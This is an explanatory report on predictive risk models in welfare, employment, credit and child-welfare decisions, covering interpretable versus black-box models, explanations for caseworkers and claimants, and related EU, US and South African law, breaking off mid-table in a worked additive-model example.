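# Predictive models in high-stakes decisions about people: when non-linear models are justified and how explanations serve caseworkers

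## How predictive models enter decisions about people

A predictive model is a formula or program that estimates the chance of an outcome for a new case. Analysts fit it to past cases whose outcomes they know. Public agencies, hospitals and employers use such models to help choose whom to support, treat, inspect or hire. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) describes how Australia's employment service began scoring jobseekers in the 1990s. The score came from 18 separately weighted items of information, such as age, education and work history. Since the same decade, US states have had to predict which claimants will use up their unemployment benefit.

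In most of these systems, the model supplies a number and an official makes the decision. That decision may determine whether a household has money this month, a patient gets a treatment, a child stays with its parents, or an applicant gets an interview. Mistakes in these decisions are hard to undo, and the people affected usually cannot take their case to another agency. An agency can err either by investigating a family that needed no investigation or by failing to investigate one that did.

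### From record to decision

The example in this section is an invented job centre run by a public employment service, the state agency that registers jobseekers and assigns them support. In one month, 1,000 people register at the centre. Of these, 200 will become long-term unemployed, which here means out of work for more than a year, but nobody yet knows which 200. The centre has 200 places on an intensive support programme. One of the new registrants is Ana, who has just lost a warehouse job.

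The process starts with the records that employment services already hold on people like Ana. Kern and colleagues, for example, used administrative files on employment, unemployment, job search and benefit receipt to build trial models for Germany. Analysts turn such records into features, the separate pieces of information that the model uses. Two of Ana's features are that she was unemployed for 14 of the past 60 months and that she has no vocational qualification.

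Someone has to define the features a model uses, even those that look like plain facts, and the outcome it predicts. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit after six months of continuous unemployment. If maternity leave is recorded as unemployment, the rule works against women, although it never mentions sex. Outcomes also vary between countries. Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands built models to predict long-term unemployment, while Ireland's predicts the move into a job. The Flemish service counts unemployment as long-term after six months.

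The model uses the features to compute a risk score, which may be a probability or a number on a scale. The agency, not the model, then sets a threshold, the score at which the recommended decision changes. The invented job centre has 200 places, so the people with the 200 highest scores get support and the threshold is the 200th-highest score.

Other rules can reverse what a score means for the person. Kern and colleagues compared three policies: support for the riskiest 10%, for the riskiest 25%, and for the middle half. The last resembles the practice of the Austrian employment service, which concentrated its measures on jobseekers with middling prospects. It assumed that those with good prospects would find work unaided, and it sent most of those with poor prospects to an outside institution. The Austrian model also gave women lower predicted chances of a quick return to work. The same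 lower score raises a woman's odds of extensive support if the agency helps people with the lowest chances first, but reduces them if it helps the middle group first.

Finally, the caseworker, the official who handles the case, makes or signs the decision. A caseworker may know things that are not in the file, such as that Ana has a job offer for next month, and may depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. It is unclear how much scores influence caseworkers, and the effect may often be small. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among child-welfare caseworkers. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When a score contradicted their own view, they explained the difference away by saying that the algorithm relied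 too heavily on history and particular risk factors and lacked context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though they showed no objection in principle to having one.

### Linear and non-linear models

A linear model adds up fixed weights, one per feature. Logistic regression, the most common kind in employment services when Kern and colleagues surveyed them, then converts the sum into a probability. An invented version for the job centre could be:

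s = −2.5 + 0.05 × (months unemployed in the past five years) + 0.8 (if the person has no vocational qualification)

probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

For Ana the sum is −2.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 = −1.0, which converts to a probability of 27%. The model is linear because a given change in an input changes everyone's sum by the same amount. Ten more months of past unemployment, for example, would add 0.5 to anyone's sum. The effect on the probability varies from person to person. The ten months would raise Ana's probability from 27% to 38%, but would raise that of someone with the same history and a qualification from 14% to 21%.

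In a non-linear model a feature's effect can bend, or can depend on other features. A bend might mean that past unemployment hardly matters up to a year and matters a great deal after that. When the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, the two have an interaction. A small decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no conditions, can contain both. Suppose that analysts at the job centre fit one and get this:

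- 12 months of past unemployment or less: 600 people, of whom 60 become long-term unemployed (score 10%)
- more than 12 months, with a vocational qualification: 240 people, of whom 60 do (score 25%)
- more than 12 months, without a qualification: 160 people, of whom 80 do (score 50%)

The score bends at the thirteenth month, which changes it abruptly, while the twelfth month has no effect. There is also an interaction, because a missing qualification adds 25 percentage points only for people with a long history of unemployment. Ana's score is now 50%, compared with 27% from the logistic regression.

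The centre can also use the tree to fill the 200 places. All 160 people in the last group get a place, and 80 of them need it. The other 40 places are assigned by lottery among the 240 people tied at 25%, and on average 10 of the 40 people chosen need one. The programme therefore reaches an average of 90 of the 200 people it is meant for. A lottery among all 1,000 registrants would reach an average of 40, and a perfect model would reach all 200. With the tree, an average of 110 people miss out on support they needed, and the same number of places go to people who would have found work within the year. These two numbers are always equal at this job centre because it has exactly as many places as people who need one.

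The calculation assumes that a service should help the people at highest risk. Kern and colleagues point out that a service could instead look for those who would gain most from the programme, which means predicting benefit rather than risk.

### Shape and readability

Whether a model can include curves and interactions is a separate question from whether people can understand it. Discussions of "complex" models often confuse the two. An agency that believes every non-linear model is unreadable will either give up accuracy it could have had or accept opacity it did not need. The small tree above is non-linear, and anyone can follow it in a minute. A linear model can be as hard to understand as any other. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that a regression with thousands of variables easily exceeds what a person can hold in mind.

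The table places the main types of model on both scales. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a more recent type that fits a separate curve for each feature. Boosted trees combine many small trees into one score. Kern and colleagues found boosted trees and the similar random forests in use in a few employment services.

| Model | What it computes | Can effects bend and interact? | Can a person read it? |
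|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ten features | One weighted sum | No, unless analysts add such terms by hand | Yes |
| Logistic regression, thousands of features | One weighted sum | No, with the same exception | Hardly |
| Small decision tree | A few yes-or-no splits | Yes, both | Yes |
| EBM | A sum of one learned curve per feature, plus a few pairwise terms | Bends freely; interacts only in the listed pairs | Yes, as a set of graphs |
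| Boosted trees | A sum of many trees, each correcting the errors of those before it | Yes, both, almost without limit | No |
| Neural network | Layer upon layer of weighted sums, with a bend after each layer | Yes, both, almost without limit | No |

An interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can read and follow. A black box is a model whose calculation is too complicated to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Even a ten-feature logistic regression is a black box to a claimant if the agency will not publish the weights. There is no sharp line between simple and complicated models. Rystrøm and colleagues, who call the readable kind "glass-box", describe a spectrum and put the boundary at the point where even experts can no longer meaningfully inspect the logic.

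They seem to overstate the trade-off between flexibility and interpretability when they call it "a technical inevitability". Their examples of readable prediction models are regressions and decision trees, but an EBM is also readable and is much more flexible than a regression. An agency can measure on its own data how much accuracy it loses by insisting on a readable model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that agencies should not use black boxes at all for high-stakes decisions.

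An agency that does use one can still offer a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. The explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computed. Suppose someone tells Ana that the tree gave her a high score because of her age. She might believe it, since older jobseekers often struggle, but the explanation is unfaithful because the tree does not use age. "More than 12 months of past unemployment and no vocational qualification" is faithful. It would remain faithful even if Ana found work the following week, because faithfulness concerns the model's calculation, not whether the prediction came true.

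### Systems in use

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is one of the best-known models in child welfare. It uses a logistic regression on historical child-welfare records to score a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Rystrøm and colleagues present it as a typical glass-box system because auditors can inspect the weights and see which variables raise the score.

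Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) screens requests for Universal Credit advances with a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and new claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how the model uses live data from the claim to compute the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little from a referral alone. The model influences which requests employees review, but they cannot override it in the usual sense because they receive no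 recommendation.

The department says the model is about three times as effective as a random sample at finding fraud risk. The record gives only that ratio, not the two rates behind it, so staff might still find no reason to refuse most of the requests it flags. If staff refused 5% of randomly chosen requests, for example, they would refuse 15% of flagged requests and find no reason to refuse the other 85%. The median delay for flagged requests that staff approve is one day longer than for automatic approvals. The department withholds the type of model and the details of its training data under the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model is linear.

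The model was still in use in April 2026. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes the department's own assessment that it "is not working as effectively as we would expect". Claimants aged 35 and over were more likely to be referred, but human reviewers were less likely to find those referrals correct. Age was the only protected characteristic for which the department could fully measure the potential for discrimination.

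A newer DWP model concerns people who already receive the benefit. In a Targeted Case Review, officials check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. According to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*, a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that algorithm-driven risk scoring played no part in selecting these cases (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). However, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department was testing a model that identifies claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

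Official statements about such systems need close reading. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department states that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That statement is compatible with both DWP models, because checking an advance or the accuracy of a claim is not formally a fraud investigation. Someone who read only that answer would probably not realise that a model was scoring requests for advances by their probability of fraud.

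A review can do harm even when an official makes every decision in it. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. One review of her claim lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for nearly £2,000. Her doctor warned the department that she was a suicide risk. The department opened another review less than three months later, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, and a third in November 2026. The harm to her began when her claim was picked for review. Nothing in the story suggests that a model picked it, but the department is now testing a model to pick claims for this kind of review.

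## Who needs an explanation, what for, and what the law demands

A caseworker deciding whether to follow a score needs different information from a claimant deciding whether to appeal. Appeal judges, auditors and developers have different tasks too. Most laws on explanations protect only one or two of these groups, and information that satisfies the law for one group can be useless to another.

### Audiences and their tasks

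Caseworkers have to judge whether a score is a good guide to the case in front of them. To do that, they need to know what outcome it predicts, which features it uses, and how often the outcome occurs among people with similar scores. At the invented job centre, the tree uses only past unemployment and vocational qualification. A caseworker who knows this can see that Ana's score leaves out her job offer, which is a good reason to override it. The caseworker can also see that the score already includes her past unemployment, so counting it again as a separate concern would be a mistake.

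Caseworkers in Wildeman's study complained that the algorithm relied too heavily on history. One way to check this for a particular family is to list the features that raised its score. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, doesn't help with this check because it measures performance over thousands of cases and doesn't show whether this family is an exception.

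People affected by a decision may want to understand it, correct it, contest it, or act to get a better decision next time. Ben, another invented registrant, has more than 12 months of past unemployment and a vocational qualification on file, so he scores 25%. He then loses the lottery for the last 40 places on the support programme. To understand the refusal, he needs to know both his score and the allocation rule, because an explanation of the model alone would leave out the lottery.

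To correct an error, Ben needs to see what the file contains. If the record were wrong and he had never finished his vocational course, the right entry would give him a score of 50% and a place without a lottery. To contest the decision, he needs to know who hears objections and whether he can dispute the allocation rule as well as the data. To act, he would need something he can sensibly change, but the tree gives him no such option. If the record were right, the only change that would raise his score to 50% would be to have no qualification. Telling Ben "without a qualification you would have got a place" can therefore help him find an error, but it is absurd as advice.

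BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer organisations, focuses first on helping people spot mistakes or discrimination and decide whether to seek redress. For this, BEUC wants people to learn the purpose of the system, the specific data it used and how those data led to the outcome. Neither a notice that "an algorithm assessed your application" nor the source code would tell them any of this.

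An appeal body or court has to decide whether the decision was lawful and properly reasoned. It needs a record made at the time of the decision: the data as they stood, the model version, the score, the threshold, and what the official saw and wrote. An explanation the agency generates months later for the hearing is weaker evidence, because the agency may have changed the model or corrected the file by then.

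Auditors look for patterns across many decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions had to compare results across age groups to see that reviewers were less likely to uphold referrals of older claimants. Explanations of individual referrals would probably not have revealed this, since each could have sounded reasonable. Auditors therefore need the model or the ability to run it, the case data, and the later outcomes, including those for people the model did not flag.

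Developers need all of that and the code. Rough post-hoc explanations are also useful to them because they can test them. If a post-hoc method suggests that the date of the last interview strongly affects many scores, a developer can remove that feature, refit the model and see how the scores change. A claimant who receives an equally rough explanation in a letter cannot check it.

### EU data protection law

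The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies the same rules to linear and non-linear models. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Public agencies will usually rely on an authorising law, which must contain its own safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who are subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

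The word "solely" appears to exclude any decision that a caseworker signs. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that exclusion in 2023 in SCHUFA (C-634/21), a case about a German credit agency. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held that credit scoring is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The ruling did not address public agencies whose staff use the agency's own scores. If courts extend the reasoning to them, a caseworker's signature will not be enough to avoid Article 22, and whether the article applies will depend on how staff use the scores. It would probably not apply to the caseworkers in Wildeman's study, who seldom changed a decision to match the score, but it might apply to an office that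 used the same model and followed nearly every score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a sufficient explanation contains. A mobile operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found her not creditworthy. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, though the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and the six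 months after hers, so that she could verify this information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It held that:

- the person has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result;
- the explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used;
- a complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step;
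- the complexity of the calculation does not release the company from the duty to explain;
- in a case like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown her.

These points allow two readings of whether organisations may use black-box models. On the strict reading, an organisation that cannot state the principles its model applied cannot comply, and since complexity is no excuse, it must not use that model for decisions covered by Article 22. A post-hoc approximation would not comply either, because it describes principles that only resemble the ones the model applied. On the permissive reading, the Court left the choice of model open and accepted a kind of explanation that an organisation can give for any working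 model. The organisation can change one item of CK's data, rerun the model and report whether the answer changes. That report will be true of the model even if nobody can follow the calculation.

The permissive reading seems closer to the judgment, but it does not make compliance easy. The Court said only that a national court *could* find such a statement sufficient. Ben's case has two features, so there are few variations to report, but with several hundred features someone has to choose which variations to mention, and a poor choice could leave out the data that mattered most. Using an interpretable model does not guarantee compliance with the ruling either. An agency that posted Ana the job centre's logistic regression formula without explanation would probably fail to comply, even though the formula is short enough to read.

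The Court was firmer about models that are black boxes only because their owners keep them secret. A company that invokes trade secrets or other people's personal data must hand the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

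### The AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act covers many decisions that a human makes with the help of a score. It classifies systems mainly by use. The high-risk systems listed in its Annex III include those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, such as healthcare, and those that employers use to select candidates, promote or dismiss people, or monitor their work. A model that ranks jobseekers for a support programme would probably count as high-risk if the programme is an essential public service. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four of the Act's articles bear on explanations.

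| Article | Who must act | What the article requires | Whom it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | A system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately; instructions that state its accuracy and limitations | The agency and its caseworkers |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and disregard or reverse the output | Caseworkers |
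| 26 | Deployer | Oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority; notice to people that the system is used in decisions about them | Caseworkers and people affected |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | People affected |

None of the four had practical force in December 2026. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The amended text, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays Articles 13, 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products,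 which can include medical devices.

The omnibus did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, so the article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus* (2025), a set of answers to member states about the proposed delay, also concluded that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect.

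The Act will apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An agency that introduces a benefits model in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged would therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, while a private employer that does the same with a hiring model would have no deadline.

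The wording of Article 13 suggests that it does not rule out black boxes for these uses. The instructions must describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", which suggests that lawmakers expected some systems to have none. Article 14 refers to interpreting the output with "the interpretation tools and methods available", a phrase that fits post-hoc methods well. One can still argue that caseworkers cannot "interpret" a score unless they can find out why the model produced it, and that a model nobody can follow is therefore not transparent enough. A provider could reply that caseworkers can interpret a score of 50% if they know what it predicts and how often such predictions come true. Knowing this would be enough for some of the caseworker's task, but not for noticing that the score leaves out a job offer.

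Article 86 is open to a similar dispute. On a narrow reading, an agency could write that an official considered the risk score along with an interview and the claimant's documents, and then give the official's reasons. The letter would describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision without explaining the score. BEUC reads the article more broadly. It points out that Article 86 and the GDPR both use the word "meaningful", and argues that the Court's reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case should apply to Article 86 too. It also wants explanations detailed enough to show whether an agency broke the Act, for instance by using biased data or lacking effective human oversight. BEUC is campaigning for guidelines that say this, so its paper is better evidence of what consumer groups want than of what courts will decide.

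The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It should therefore matter most for decisions that a caseworker makes with real discretion, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article will probably have limited practical impact because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems.

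### Platform work

The EU has stricter rules for delivery riders and others who find work through digital platforms. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, workers can obtain an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and can discuss it with a human contact. If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for a review. A human must make any decision to suspend or terminate an account. Platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their automated systems and the relative importance of each. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these duties into national law.

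The directive does not explicitly forbid any type of model. A platform could keep using a black box to flag accounts and have a manager investigate each one and write down independent reasons. But if the manager has only the score to go on, it is hard to see what those reasons could contain.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, a set of recommendations from March 2026, covers systems that rely on parameters nobody can describe in human terms. The campaign group asks companies that use such systems to admit the difficulty, explain how they built the tool and how they check it for bias, and show examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. It does not ask them to drop the systems. Most of this information would serve an auditor or a trade union better than a rider who wants to know why the platform suspended her account.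 For ordinary inputs, the group suggests a rating as simple as high, medium or low importance. It also warns companies not to hide the real data behind a parameter computed by another algorithm, such as a risk score.

### The United States

American law has separate rules on giving reasons in different fields, and the rule for credit is the most developed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just tell them that they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. This standard serves affected people well because a short list of true reasons may expose an error in their file.

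Principal reasons are easy to find in a linear model, where each feature adds its own amount to the score. Interactions between features make them harder to find. Ana scores 50% on the job centre's tree. With a short history of unemployment she would have scored 10%, or 40 points less, and with a qualification 25%, or 25 points less. The two differences add up to 65 points, more than her whole score, because part of the effect comes from combining long unemployment with no qualification. Anyone can still explain this tree in a sentence, but a lender using a black box with thousands of such combinations has to rely on a post-hoc method to select the reasons. Regulation B does not forbid that, but a lender whose method picks the wrong reasons has broken the rule, however accurate the model is.

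Courts have applied constitutional and administrative law to the formulas that set home-care support under Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the state had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because its notices did not let people tell why their budgets had fallen and the formula was unreliable. Arkansas used an algorithm to assign hours of home care. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state supreme court upheld a temporary halt to its use in a dispute over whether the state had given proper public notice of the switch to the algorithm.

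Neither outcome depended on whether the formula was linear. The Idaho ruling can support a ban on any model whose results a claimant cannot challenge. It can equally support a narrower rule that lets the state use any reliable formula if its notices give real reasons. The narrower rule assumes a weaker constitutional requirement and is probably the safer guide to other cases.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, attempted a general rule for consequential decisions in fields such as employment, healthcare and essential government services. Deployers would have had to give people who received an adverse decision the principal reasons for it, including how far the AI system contributed, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. This again would have left black-box models legal for anyone able to supply true reasons. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, before these duties took effect,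 and a federal executive order that December singled it out for criticism. The law may have changed since, so anyone planning to rely on it will need to check the current text.

In healthcare, under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued revised guidance on this exemption in January 2026. A black box that fails the condition is still legal, but it is regulated as a device, and its maker may have to show the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness. Outside testing can therefore take the place of the clinician's review. Hospitals might reasonably prefer a well-tested black box to a readable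 tool that nobody has tested, although a doctor using the black box would have less information for judging its recommendation when a patient is unusual.

### The South African grant case

A South African court struck down automated checks that were simple enough for anyone to understand. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month (about $23) to people with almost no income. Rules adopted in 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the results of automated checks as final. Appeals were also online-only. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how the system searched applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. One criterion was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, even though the money might be a loan or belong to someone else.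 The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022.

On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026) explains that the system excluded anyone whose income it assessed as above R624, and that the court held that automation had unfairly shut out eligible people. An accurate explanation would have been easy to write: "You received a deposit of R700, so we treated it as income." If the R700 was a loan, this would have shown the applicant what had gone wrong, but it would have helped only if someone had the power to accept the correction.

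The campaigners who brought the case told the appeal court that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33% and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of database exclusions were wrong, and the people who appealed were typical of those excluded, about a third of appeals should have succeeded instead of one in a hundred. Both figures come from one side of the dispute, and the people who appealed may not have been typical. Even so, a gap that large would suggest that the appeals repeated the original checks instead of correcting them.

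It is debatable whether the judgment bars automated decisions in general. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026), in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, argue that checks without human review cannot capture how people with informal livelihoods live, which would count against almost any fully automated test of income. Gaffley writes that automated decisions are "not inherently unlawful" but need monitoring. All three work for organisations on the same side of the appeal. Gaffley's institute intervened as a friend of the court, and the other two work for the legal centre that represents the institute.

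The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people without phones, internet access or digital skills. The government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year.

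## Interpretable models that can capture non-linear effects

The South African income check was easy to explain because it was crude. It could not separate loans from wages, but interpretable models can make finer distinctions. Point scores, small decision trees and additive models can all include non-linear effects and interactions, and a person can still trace how one case got its score.

### Point scores

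A point score assigns whole-number points to facts about a person, adds them up and converts the total to a risk using a printed table. Doctors have long used such scores because they can work them out at the bedside. To build one, analysts usually sort each numerical feature into bands, fit a logistic regression to the bands, divide the weights by a common unit and round them. They then find how often the outcome occurred among past cases with each total. The score can capture non-linear effects because each band has its own points, but analysts have to add any interaction between features as a separate item.

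The job centre's tree can be rewritten as a point score with two items:

- more than 12 months of past unemployment: 1 point
- more than 12 months of past unemployment and no vocational qualification: 1 further point

A total of 0 means a risk of 10%, 1 means 25% and 2 means 50%. Ana has 2 points and Ben has 1. The conversion is exact because each point triples the odds, which are 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1 in the three groups. With real data the conversion is rarely exact, and rounding the weights loses information. If one point stands for 0.5 in the regression's sum, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 both become one point, although the second is more than twice the first. RiskSLIM, a method developed by the computer scientists Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, avoids rounding by searching directly for the best whole-number weights.

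Poland's employment service introduced a point score in 2014 that placed each jobseeker in one of three profiles based on their answers to 24 questions. The profile determined what help the person could get. The score was simple enough to calculate on paper, but it was still a black box to jobseekers because the ministry did not publish the points for each answer. They could not check their result or find out which answer had made the difference.

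Caseworkers in Poland could change the profile that a tool gave a jobseeker, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (Räz, 2025) cites the tool as an example of caseworkers disengaging from a decision that had in effect become automatic. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government should have set out the use of jobseekers' data in a statute instead of a ministerial regulation, and the country abolished the profiling in 2019.

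### Small decision trees

A program that builds a decision tree tries every feature and every possible cut-off, and keeps the split that best separates people with different outcomes. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, gives the chance that two people drawn at random from the group have different outcomes. Among the job centre's 1,000 registrants, 20% become long-term unemployed, so the impurity is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Splitting them at 12 months of past unemployment lowers the average impurity to 0.29.

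The program then looks for the best split within each new group. Among people with more than 12 months of past unemployment, splitting by qualification lowers the figure from 0.455 to 0.425. The program stops when further splits would lower the figure too little or leave too few people in a group. A person's score is the share of past cases in the same final group that had the outcome.

Denmark used a much larger tree of this kind from July 2015 to August 2017 to flag newly unemployed people at high risk of staying unemployed for 26 weeks or more (Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen, 2024, *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*). Its features came from a voluntary online survey and official records, and included age, ethnicity, education, former industry, and past employment and benefits. The tree divides people into 27 groups using features other than age, and in 19 of these the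 result then depends on age. Few people could take in the whole tree at once, but the path for one person is short. For instance, a jobseeker who had no job in the previous year and trained in health counts as high-risk only if she is over 29.

Such cut-offs are a weakness of trees, because a birthday can change someone's category overnight. Harmon and colleagues used the cut-offs to measure the tool's effect on jobseekers. Everyone flagged as high-risk saw an on-screen message that finding work might be challenging for them. They compared jobseekers just above an age cut-off, most of whom got the message, with those just below it. Six months later, those just above the cut-off were seven percentage points less likely to be receiving unemployment benefit.

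That figure includes people who gave up looking for work. Young men and older women mainly left unemployment for jobs. Young women were more likely to move to parental benefits or to leave without a job, and older men were more likely to move to sickness benefits. The tree thus affected people who differed only slightly in age, and the warning may have left some of them worse off.

Denmark revised the model after August 2017. *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), a complaint by the national human rights institute, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, objected that the tool treated immigrants and the descendants of non-Western immigrants as higher risk. The institute argued that this was direct ethnic discrimination. It could identify the problem because the agency's own guide described how the tool used jobseekers' origin. The complaint also warned that caseworkers might struggle to understand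 why the tool had assessed a person as it did.

STAR (2021), the agency that ran the tool, interviewed caseworkers and managers at eight job centres and two unemployment funds, along with eight jobseekers. Beskæftigelsesministeriet's *Profilafklaringsværktøjet* (2022), a letter from the employment minister to parliament, reports that few offices used the tool systematically and that caseworkers relied more on a ten-question preparation form than on the risk assessment. Some jobseekers did not realise that the tool was voluntary or that it assessed their risk. Data protection rules allow agencies to collect only the data they need, and the agency saw no professional reason to keep the assessment, so it ended in March 2022. The preparation form stayed in use. The equality board had not yet decided the complaint when the minister wrote.

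### Additive models

An additive model has a curve for each feature and adds up the values it reads off the curves:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome is its probability, p. The function g converts the expected outcome to a scale on which effects add up, usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant b is the starting value for everyone. Each fᵢ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which lets them interact. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

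Statisticians introduced additive models in the 1980s, and Microsoft Research later developed the EBM, which builds the curves from small decision trees. Liyanage and Thayasivam describe the method in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). In outline, the fitting program works like this:

1. It sorts the values of each numerical feature into bins and gives everyone the same starting score.
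2. It takes one feature and fits a small tree that uses nothing else. The tree predicts the current errors, which are the gaps between the actual outcomes and the model's probabilities.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction to that feature's curve. This fraction is the learning rate.
4. It recalculates the errors and moves to the next feature, cycling through all of them many times. Each feature's trees add up to one curve, which the program stores as a lookup table.
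5. It looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors, and fits a surface for each of the best few.
6. It repeats the process on different subsamples of the past cases and averages the results, so that the curves depend less on chance.

At the job centre, everyone would start with a predicted risk of 20%. The first tree might split people by past unemployment. If 35% of those with more than 12 months of past unemployment become long-term unemployed, and 10% of the rest do, the starting prediction is 15 percentage points too low for the first group and 10 too high for the second. With a learning rate of 0.01, the program makes a hundredth of this correction before it fits a tree to qualification. Nearly all of the error is still there, so qualification can account for part of it. With a much higher rate, the model would attribute whatever the two features have in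 common to past unemployment, merely because it came first.

Suppose that the finished EBM also uses age, and that Ana is 51. Her calculation could look like this:

| Term | Ana's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, b | same for everyone | −1.6 |
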